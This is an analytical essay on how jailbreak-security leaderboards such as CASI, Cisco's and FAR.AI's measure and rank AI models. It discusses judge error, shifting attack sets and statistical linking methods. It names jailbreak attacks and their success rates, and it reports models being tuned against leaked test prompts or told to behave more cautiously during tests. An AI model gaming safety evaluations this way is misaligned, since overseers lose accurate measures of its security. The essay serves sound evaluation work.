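Timm and colleagues report that changing such assumptions never altered the models' order, but it does change their labels. They label safeguards that cost less than $500 to break as weak, those that cost up to $5,000 as moderate, and those above that as strong. In cyber, Gemini 3.1 Pro is moderate at $581 if the attacker screens first, and strong at $6,200 if not. A "strong" label would mislead most buyers if the model has known universal jailbreaks.

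A jailbreak counts as universal only if it works on at least 54 of an area's 72 requests. A slight improvement in a model's safeguards could therefore remove dozens of universal jailbreaks from its total if most of them were just above that threshold.

Judge error makes this threshold harder to reach than it looks. FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers found and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to be recorded at 75% (calculated). In biology the judges missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would be recorded at about 67%, below the threshold. This may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem so secure in biology. The miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, though, because ten passed the threshold in biology against the older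 Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect the comparison between models, but they could test this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Human reviewers found no successful attacks in the sampled answers from Anthropic and OpenAI models, so nobody knows how many the judges would miss from those developers' models. Still, the gap between 63 universal jailbreaks and none is probably too large for judge error to explain.

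FAR.AI also set a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires safeguards good enough that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets dangerous help from the model. Any number of models can pass, and a new release can't make an existing model fail. But a pass mark stops distinguishing between models once most of them reach it. Two of the three older models FAR.AI tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so four of the seven models are indistinguishable by this measure.

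FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks improve. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are more expensive but work better against strong safeguards. If a later version includes them, a model that passes today could fail without having changed. The version number would at least show that the test had changed, which a rank alone does not.

Testing a predecessor with the same attacks also rules out a harder test as the reason two models' results differ. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 this way, two weeks apart. None of the ten universal jailbreaks found for Grok 4.3 in biology worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

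### Do the leaderboards agree?

In March 2026, Anthropic models held eight places in Cisco's first top ten and seven in CASI's. Both lists also included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano. These counts may overstate how strongly the rankings agree, because they depend partly on how many versions of each company's models a publisher lists. CASI's seven Anthropic models included four generations of Claude Sonnet.

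Comparing scores for individual models is more informative. The table below shows five models with results on both leaderboards. The CASI scores are from May 2026 and Cisco's are from its March tests. Some of Cisco's figures are calculated from its other published results.

| Model | CASI | Cisco, single prompts | Cisco, conversations | Cisco, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.15 | 97.4 | 87.0 | 92.2 |
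| GPT-5.4 | 95.42 | 97.3 | 75.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 93 | 95.3 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 90.4 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

CASI ranks these models in the same order as Cisco's single-prompt tests, except that it ties Nano and Mini. In Cisco's conversation tests, the order reverses for eight of the ten pairs of models, and GPT-5.4 falls from second to last. A company building a chatbot for long conversations could reasonably choose GPT-5.4 based on CASI and Mini based on Cisco's results. Mini also beat Nano on ARS, F5's own score for multi-step attacks, by 91.58 to 88.22 in July 2026.

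FAR.AI and CASI give similar results for some of the most and least secure models. In August 2026, Fable 5 had the highest CASI score and Grok 4.5 the lowest, 25 points below Grok 4.3. Their results differ for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5 scored 26 points below Opus 4.8 on CASI in June and 11 points below it in July. OpenAI may protect GPT-5.5 especially well against requests about weapons and cyber attacks, the only subjects FAR.AI tests. FAR.AI's threshold would also exclude attacks that work half the time, however many there were.

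In Cisco's tests, conversational attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. This fits F5's October 2025 results for Grok 4 Fast, but not F5's June 2026 conclusion that reasoning versions reliably score worse. Timm and colleagues also write that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak.

### Checking CASI against studies of single attacks

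In July 2026, F5 cited an outside study as evidence that CASI "measures something real". The study tested 26 models against one attack, Adversarial Tales, and F5 wrote that the most resistant were "the same ones that top our CASI board".

The study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), left out at least seven of the models in F5's July top ten, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It did include Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate, at 33%. The next four places went to GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 and Grok 4, not to Anthropic's other models.

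Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the clearest mismatch between CASI and the study. Its CASI in November 2025 was only 0.03 points below Haiku 4.5's, but the study's attack succeeded against it 56% of the time, 23 percentage points more than against Haiku. With 40 prompts per model, the margin of error on that gap is about 21 points (calculated), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

A fairer comparison uses CASI scores from around the time of the study. Seven of the study's models have scores in F5's tables or notes from October 2025 to March 2026. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about 0.5 (calculated), which is moderate agreement, and most of the disagreement comes from Sonnet 4.5.

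F5 also cited the study's averages for each company, in which Anthropic came first with 47.5%. OpenAI was close behind with 50.0%, but its average includes two open-weight models with rates of 57% and 77%. The three GPT-5 models alone average 38.7% (calculated), which is better than Anthropic's average. As with CASI's monthly averages, the result depends on which models are included.

Caution is also needed because F5 added Adversarial Tales to its own attack set that same month, so the July scores and the study are not fully independent. The ranking of models also changes from one attack to the next. When Bisconti and colleagues earlier tried a different attack on 25 of the same models, OpenAI's were the most resistant.

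Morality Dilemma, the attack that F5 Labs featured a month later, shows nearly the opposite pattern, though F5 didn't compare the results with CASI. In the original study of six models, the attack succeeded least often against the small Llama 3.1 8B (44.8%). Four of the six models also have published CASI scores from 2025. Four of the six possible pairs among them rank in the opposite order on CASI from the study (calculated).

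| Model | Attack success rate | CASI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.7% | 50.97 (August) |
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 82.34 (September) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.2% | 94.57 (August) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 57.08 (May) |

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Morality Attacks* (Su, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 10,300 cases to test whether an attacker could change a model's verdict on a moral question. Its results are weak evidence against CASI, because a model can fail that test without giving anyone dangerous information. Following instructions well may even make a model more likely to fail, which is how the researchers explain the larger models' results, according to F5 Labs.

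The choice of models may also have affected the order. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Morality Attacks*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the misleading material used in the attacks. The attacks also misled Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, perhaps because text in its own style was more likely to mislead it.

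## How to make one month comparable with the next

To compare two editions, readers need to know how last month's models would score on this month's test, and which models and results went into each edition's table. Publishers rarely provide either. The table below lists the main cases from the CASI and ARS archive.

| Case | Apparent change | Likely cause | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
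| Average score, June 2025 | Up 7% | Three strong models replaced three weak ones | Comparing only the models in both tables |
| Average score, August 2025 | Down 12.5% | Harder attacks, perhaps with weak newcomers | The same comparison on the full list |
| Top-ten mean, April 2026 | Down 3.9 points | F5 left out some high scorers | A list of every model tested |
| Continuing models, June 2026 | All seven down | A harsher test | Unchanged open-weight models |
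| Grok 4.3, August 2026 | Up 54 points | An easier test and probably a real improvement | An unchanged model with a similarly low score |
| GPT-5, February 2026 | Down about 30 points | A new attack or a silent update | Scores for each type of attack |
| Phi-4's ARS, July 2025 to June 2026 | None | F5 reprinted an old result | Test dates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | The lead changes four times | A near tie | Margins of error |

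A change in the model itself is a leading explanation only for GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, and outsiders can't confirm it for either. In the other cases, most of what readers saw came from the publisher's list, test or records.

### Matched comparisons and chaining

A matched comparison needs only the published scores. It takes the average change in score among models that appear in both of two consecutive editions, then adds up these averages over successive pairs of editions. From May to August 2025, the three average changes were −0.19, +0.38 and −3.50 points, for a total of −3.3.

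The table below continues this chain for a year, with all figures calculated from the F5 Labs archive. The March 2026 row shows changes since January because the archived February table is wrong.

| Edition | Models with scores in both tables | Average change | Running total | Models left from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | −0.19 | −0.2 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 10 | +0.38 | +0.2 | 7 |
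| August 2025 | 8 | −3.50 | −3.3 | 6 |
| September 2025 | 5 | +1.77 | −1.5 | 5 |
| October 2025 | 8 | −1.44 | −3.0 | 4 |
| November 2025 | 6 | +0.53 | −2.4 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 8 | +0.49 | −1.9 | 2 |
| January 2026 | 9 | +0.46 | −1.5 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 8 | +0.61 | −0.9 | 1 |
| April 2026 | 3 | +0.86 | 0.0 | 0 |
| May 2026 | 6 | −0.23 | −0.2 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 7 | −10.69 | −10.9 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 6 | +2.46 | −8.5 | 0 |
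| August 2026 | 6 | +9.62 | +1.1 | 0 |

Over these 15 months, the mean of the top ten rose by 22.1 points, from 71.93 to 93.99, but the chained total rose by only 1.1. Nearly all of the increase in the mean came from replacing models, not from higher scores for models already in the table.

The running total is only a rough guide, because some links depend on very few models. The April 2026 link uses three models, all from Anthropic, so it can't show whether the test changed for other companies' models. In July 2026, GPT-5.5's gain of 13.12 points accounts for most of the average change, which would be +0.32 without it.

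A direct comparison can also give a very different result from the chained total, because when few models remain, one model's bad month can change the conclusion. By December 2025, the chained total was −1.9, but the only two models left from May, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had lost 6.27 and 8.12 points. By March, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had recovered to within 0.4 points of its May score, a change close to the chained total of −0.9.

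Price statisticians have the same problem when shops replace their products. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) covers eight years of household purchases and more than 290,000 products. By the last month, only 32% of spending went on products that households had also bought in the first month. After six months, two of the original ten models remained in the CASI table, which is a smaller share.

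Chaining keeps a price index up to date, but it can introduce an error called chain drift. Fox and colleagues found that one standard chained index showed prices falling by 16% over eight years, while a method free of drift showed them rising by 2.5%. One reason is that shoppers stockpile during a sale and buy little afterwards, so the index gives the price cut more weight than the later return to the normal price.

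A leaderboard average gives every model the same weight, so it can't drift in that way, but it can drift when models enter and leave. Suppose the cutoff for the top ten is 75 and a model's monthly scores repeat the sequence 84, 78, 72. The chain includes each fall from 84 to 78 but misses the fall to 72, which takes the model out of the table, and the rise to 84, which brings it back. The chain therefore records a 6-point loss for the model every three months, even though the model isn't getting worse over time. Using the full list of tested models would prevent this.

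Drift-free methods compare every month with every other month. From May to August 2025, the direct comparison gives a change of −3.83 points, the indirect comparison through June gives −3.11, and the one through July gives −4.08. The standard formula averages all three, counting the direct comparison twice, for a result of −3.7 (calculated).

However, each new month changes the earlier results. Statistical agencies avoid revisions by calculating the index over a limited period, such as 25 months, and joining the periods, which brings back some drift. Even then, Fox and colleagues found that drift was worst for types of product with high turnover. The top-ten tables for May 2025 and April 2026 also can't be compared directly, because they have no models in common.

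Matched comparisons also leave out models that drop off the leaderboard. If three of ten models drop off, and their scores fell by an average of 5 points more than those of the other seven, the matched average change will look 1.5 points better than the average change for all ten (calculated).

### Overlap months

In an overlap month, the publisher tests the same models with both the old and the new attack sets. Older models then have scores on the new set, which they would otherwise lack.

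Price statisticians use the same method when a product is replaced. In an example from the IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter of a manual on consumer prices, an old product costs 25 in January and 28 in February. Its replacement costs 30 in February and 35 in March. Comparing 25 with 35 suggests a 40% price rise. The overlap method multiplies the two products' price ratios, 28/25 × 35/30, which gives a rise of 31%. It treats the February gap between 28 and 30 as a difference in quality.

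For security scores, the equivalent gap is the difference in difficulty between two attack sets. In this invented example, a publisher tests three models with both sets in March, then adds Model D in April and uses only the new set.

| Model | March, old set | March, new set | Difference in log-odds | April, new set | April, converted to the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 86 | −0.63 | 86 | 92.0 |
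| B | 84 | 74 | −0.61 | 81 | 88.9 |
| C | 70 | 55 | −0.65 | 55 | 69.6 |
| D (new) | – | – | – | 78 | 86.9 |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert both March scores for each model to log-odds and find the average difference, here −0.63.
2. Subtract that difference from each April score's log-odds, which here means adding 0.63.
3. Convert the results back to scores.

The harder test lowered Model B's score by 10 points and an improvement in the model raised it by 7, so the score fell from 84 to 81. Without the overlap, B would seem to have become less secure, and Model D would seem less secure than B was in March, even though D's converted score is higher.

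Using points instead of log-odds would distort the results. The new set lowered the three scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding 10.3 to every April score would put Model A above its score on the old set, at 96.3, and Model C below its old score, at 65.3, although neither model changed.

Only some models need a second test in an overlap month. If F5 retested ten models with 10,000 old prompts each, it would add 100,000 answers to the roughly 550,000 from a run of 55 models, an increase of 18% (calculated). Both tests should take place on the same day so that providers have little chance to update a model in between.

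The method works poorly when a new attack affects some models much more than others, because the same correction won't be right for all of them. Errors also build up with each splice. Suppose a publisher changes its attack set every month for a year and uses seven overlap models each time. If their log-odds shifts varied as little as those from July to August 2026, a spliced score of 90 would have a margin of error from about 87 to 92. If they varied as much as in June 2026, it would be from about 77 to 96 (calculated). Changing the attack set once a quarter would reduce this error by cutting the number of splices in a year from twelve to four.

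The IMF advises against waiting to replace a product until it is near the end of its life, when shops may be selling it at unusual prices. Similarly, a publisher should do the overlap test before providers have patched most of the old attacks. The IMF also advises against assuming that the price did not change in the month of replacement. A publisher would make the same mistake by adjusting a new attack set to keep the average score unchanged, because this would hide any real change in the models that month.

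### A fixed core and a refreshed part

A publisher can also reuse part of its attack set each month. It might run the same 2,000 private prompts every month, add 8,000 new ones, and report the two scores separately. The score on the repeated prompts would show whether a model had changed, and the score on the new prompts would show how it handled recent attacks. A single combined score would not separate the two.

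The leaderboard has not always had a stable core of prompts. According to CalypsoAI's *Model Security Leaderboards* (2025), agents generated the entire attack pack in August 2025 and again in September. The notes mention no prompts carried over between the two months.

A core of 2,000 prompts is large enough to detect fairly small changes. For a model that resists 95% of them, the margin of error on a month-to-month change is about 1.4 points if each test is independent (calculated). Repeating the same prompts each month should reduce that margin.

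However, the core can't stay completely private, because every prompt sent to a hosted model passes through its provider's servers. The provider may then train on the prompt or block it. In 2025, CalypsoAI suspected providers of doing much the same with well-known attacks.

Comparing the two scores can reveal this problem. Suppose a hosted model's core score rises from 85 to 95 over six months, but its score on new attacks stays at 80. If unchanged open-weight models keep the same scores on both parts, the provider has probably learned to stop the core attacks without making the model much more secure in general.

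The core also becomes less useful when nearly every model resists it. A publisher could replace a quarter of its prompts every three months and test models on both the outgoing and incoming prompts for one month. The IMF describes statistical agencies using this kind of overlap to link old and new samples of products. Replacing prompts more often reduces the damage from leaks but requires more of these links.

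### Control models on the tester's own hardware

An open-weight control model shows how much the test has changed, even if the publisher replaces every prompt. The tester should download the model once, record a checksum to prove the file stays the same, and fix the software, instructions and settings used to run it. Using a hosting company's copy is less reliable because the host can change any of these.

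Phi-4 could have served as a reference model in 2025. Its CASI fell from 82.47 in May to 76.20 in December, a drop of 0.38 in log-odds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 88.11 to 79.99 over the same period. Adding 0.38 log-odds back to Claude's December score raises it to about 85.5, so changes in the test may account for roughly two thirds of its decline (calculated). This assumes that F5 ran Phi-4 the same way each time, which its tables don't show.

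One control model isn't enough, because its score is noisy and a new attack may work unusually well or badly against it. A better set of controls would include models from several developers and cover the whole range of scores. In 2026, Nemotron-3 Ultra could have represented the top of the range, GLM-5.2 the middle and Qwen3.5-2B the bottom. The largest of these need expensive servers, but a model of Phi-4's size is much cheaper to run.

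Controls become less representative as they age. Attackers may stop writing prompts that work on old models, or newer models may share weaknesses that the controls lack. The tester should therefore run old and new controls together for several months before retiring the old ones.

Control models can show that the test has changed, but not which part. To check the judge separately, the tester can give it the same few thousand stored answers every month. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the verdicts comes from the judge rather than the attacks.

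### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) was developed for educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. For a security leaderboard, the models are the students and the attacks are the questions. A common version of the formula is:

P(model m resists attack j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the model's strength, bⱼ is the attack's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the attack separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose strength equals an attack's difficulty has a 50% chance of resisting it. If every attack had a discrimination of 1, the log-odds of resistance would be strength minus difficulty.

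Models or attacks that appear in two editions can be used to put both editions on one scale. In an invented example, every attack has a discrimination of 1, and March's attack has a difficulty of 0. Model A resists it 88% of the time, so A's strength is 2.0 in log-odds. In April, A resists a new attack 73% of the time, which is 1.0 in log-odds, so the new attack's difficulty is 1.0. Model D, tested only in April, resists the new attack 82% of the time, which is 1.5 in log-odds, so D's strength is 2.5. D is stronger than A, even though its published score of 82 is lower than A's 88 from March.

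This calculation assumes that A did not change between the editions. An unchanged attack could link the editions instead, even if every model changed. If two editions have no models or attacks in common, IRT can't compare them, because adding 10 to every strength and difficulty in one edition would not change how well the formula fits.

#### Linking capability benchmarks

The best-known use of this approach in AI measures capability, not security. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score (calculated), but the overlaps were enough to estimate all the models and benchmarks together. They used the same formula, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, and fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to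 0 and its slope to 1.

The fit was good for benchmarks with many scores, but a single number can't describe every ability. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. A security leaderboard would have the opposite problem with attacks that almost every model resists.

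The method now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval. A simple correction for difficulty may not be enough, because equally difficult benchmarks can have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but as a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Two attack sets could differ in the same way.

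CASI would not fit this system without changes. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends are weak evidence of how strong a model is. Claude Haiku 4.5 has nine usable scores in the archived CASI tables, all above 92, so it would not qualify. CASI would need harder attacks to place the leading models accurately.

Refitting all the data together can also change old results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's index may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models. A leaderboard could prevent this by keeping the estimated difficulties fixed and calculating only the new models' strengths. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* similarly reuses difficulties and slopes from the general index to score models in areas such as mathematics.

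#### Applying it to safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied IRT to safety data from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so a harder test should shift some models more than others in log-odds. Corrections based on an overlap month or a control model are therefore approximations.

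They also found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A security leaderboard may likewise need separate scales, such as one for jailbreaks and one for prompt injections.

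IRT can make small differences near the top of a scale look large. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six safety benchmarks. On one with 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated strengths ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This spread is useful for separating a score of 95.7% (43 failures) from one of 99.9% (one failure). But scores of 99.8% and 99.9% differ by a single failure (calculated), which is too small a difference to rank two models reliably with any formula.

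Once researchers know how difficult the prompts are, they can use far fewer. Spagliardi and colleagues closely reproduced full rankings using fixed subsets with 80% to 99.8% fewer prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten prompts for some benchmarks when they chose each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. With 50 prompts, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A publisher with a core of 2,000 prompts probably doesn't need a complicated selection method.

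The same analysis can flag unusual patterns of answers. A model that resists difficult attacks but fails easy ones may have been trained on the difficult ones. In human exams, such a pattern can indicate cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this idea to detect models instructed to behave more cautiously on part of a test and caught at least 80% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate. They did not test models trained on leaked prompts.

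The main drawback of IRT is its need for data. It requires the result for each prompt, and its estimates are unstable when there are few models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT to one benchmark separately for each half of their models, the prompts that seemed most informative in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. F5's July 2026 run had only 55 models. Both safety studies also used fixed benchmarks, so it is still unknown how well IRT would link monthly sets of new jailbreaks.

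### What to record

Good records would have resolved several of the archive's puzzles without any new tests.

| Record | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and safeguards | Whether F5 tested the same Grok 4 in August and October 2025 |
| Date of each test | That Phi-4's ARS was a reprinted result |
| Inclusion rule and full list of tested models | Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 was missing in April 2026 |
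| Settings and hosting service | Whether Qwen3.5-27B ran differently in June 2026 |
| Log of changes to attacks, weights and judge | What lowered scores in June 2026 and raised them in August |
| Frozen copy of every edition | The real CASI table for February 2026 |
| Margins of error | Whether a lead of 0.39 points means anything |

A version number for the whole leaderboard is useful but can't replace these details. CalypsoAI let readers open earlier editions by version number from April 2025, but a single table could still contain results from several months.

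A leaderboard could keep each monthly table as published and add a separate series that recalculates past results under the current method. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics takes a similar approach to inflation. It does not revise past values of its main consumer price index when its methods change, but it publishes a research series that estimates what earlier inflation would have been under current methods.

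A leaderboard publisher can store the models' answers and score them again if it later changes the judge or the scoring weights. This is an advantage over price indexes, since nobody can go back and collect last year's prices. At 2 kilobytes each, 550,000 answers would take up about 1.1 gigabytes (calculated). The publisher would have to keep them secure, since some would contain dangerous information. Stored answers can't show how an old hosted model would have responded to a new attack, so they don't replace overlap months.

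### What to check when a model moves five places

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini fell from fifth place in the April 2026 CASI table to tenth in May. A reader can investigate a move like this with the following checks, starting with the quickest. The figures come from F5 Labs or are calculated from its tables.

1. **Compare the scores.** Sort both tables by score, and check that the model's score is new and not a reprint. Mini's fell from 89.97 to 87.11, so F5 had retested it. Its ARS was 91.90 in both months and had been carried forward.
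2. **Remove the models that appear in only one table.** Four of the models above Mini in May were not in April's table. Among the six continuing models, Mini fell only from fifth to sixth, when GPT-5.4 Nano overtook it. The changed list therefore explains four of the five places.
3. **Compare the change with the margin of error.** Mini lost 2.86 points. The margin is about 0.9 points with 10,000 independent prompts and 2.8 with an effective 1,000, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.
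4. **Look for a common shift.** Three of the six continuing models gained points and three lost points, so there is no sign of a general change in the test. An open-weight control would be better evidence, but the two tables don't share one that can be identified with confidence.
5. **Check the version, settings and hosting.** F5 does not list these for Mini. The running cost implied by its tables stayed the same, so they give no sign of a new hosting service.
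6. **Read the notes on new attacks.** F5 added BiasJailbreak in May, and it may have affected Mini more than the other models.
7. **Wait for another result before blaming the provider.** A month later, Mini was back up in fourth place, although its score had fallen again.
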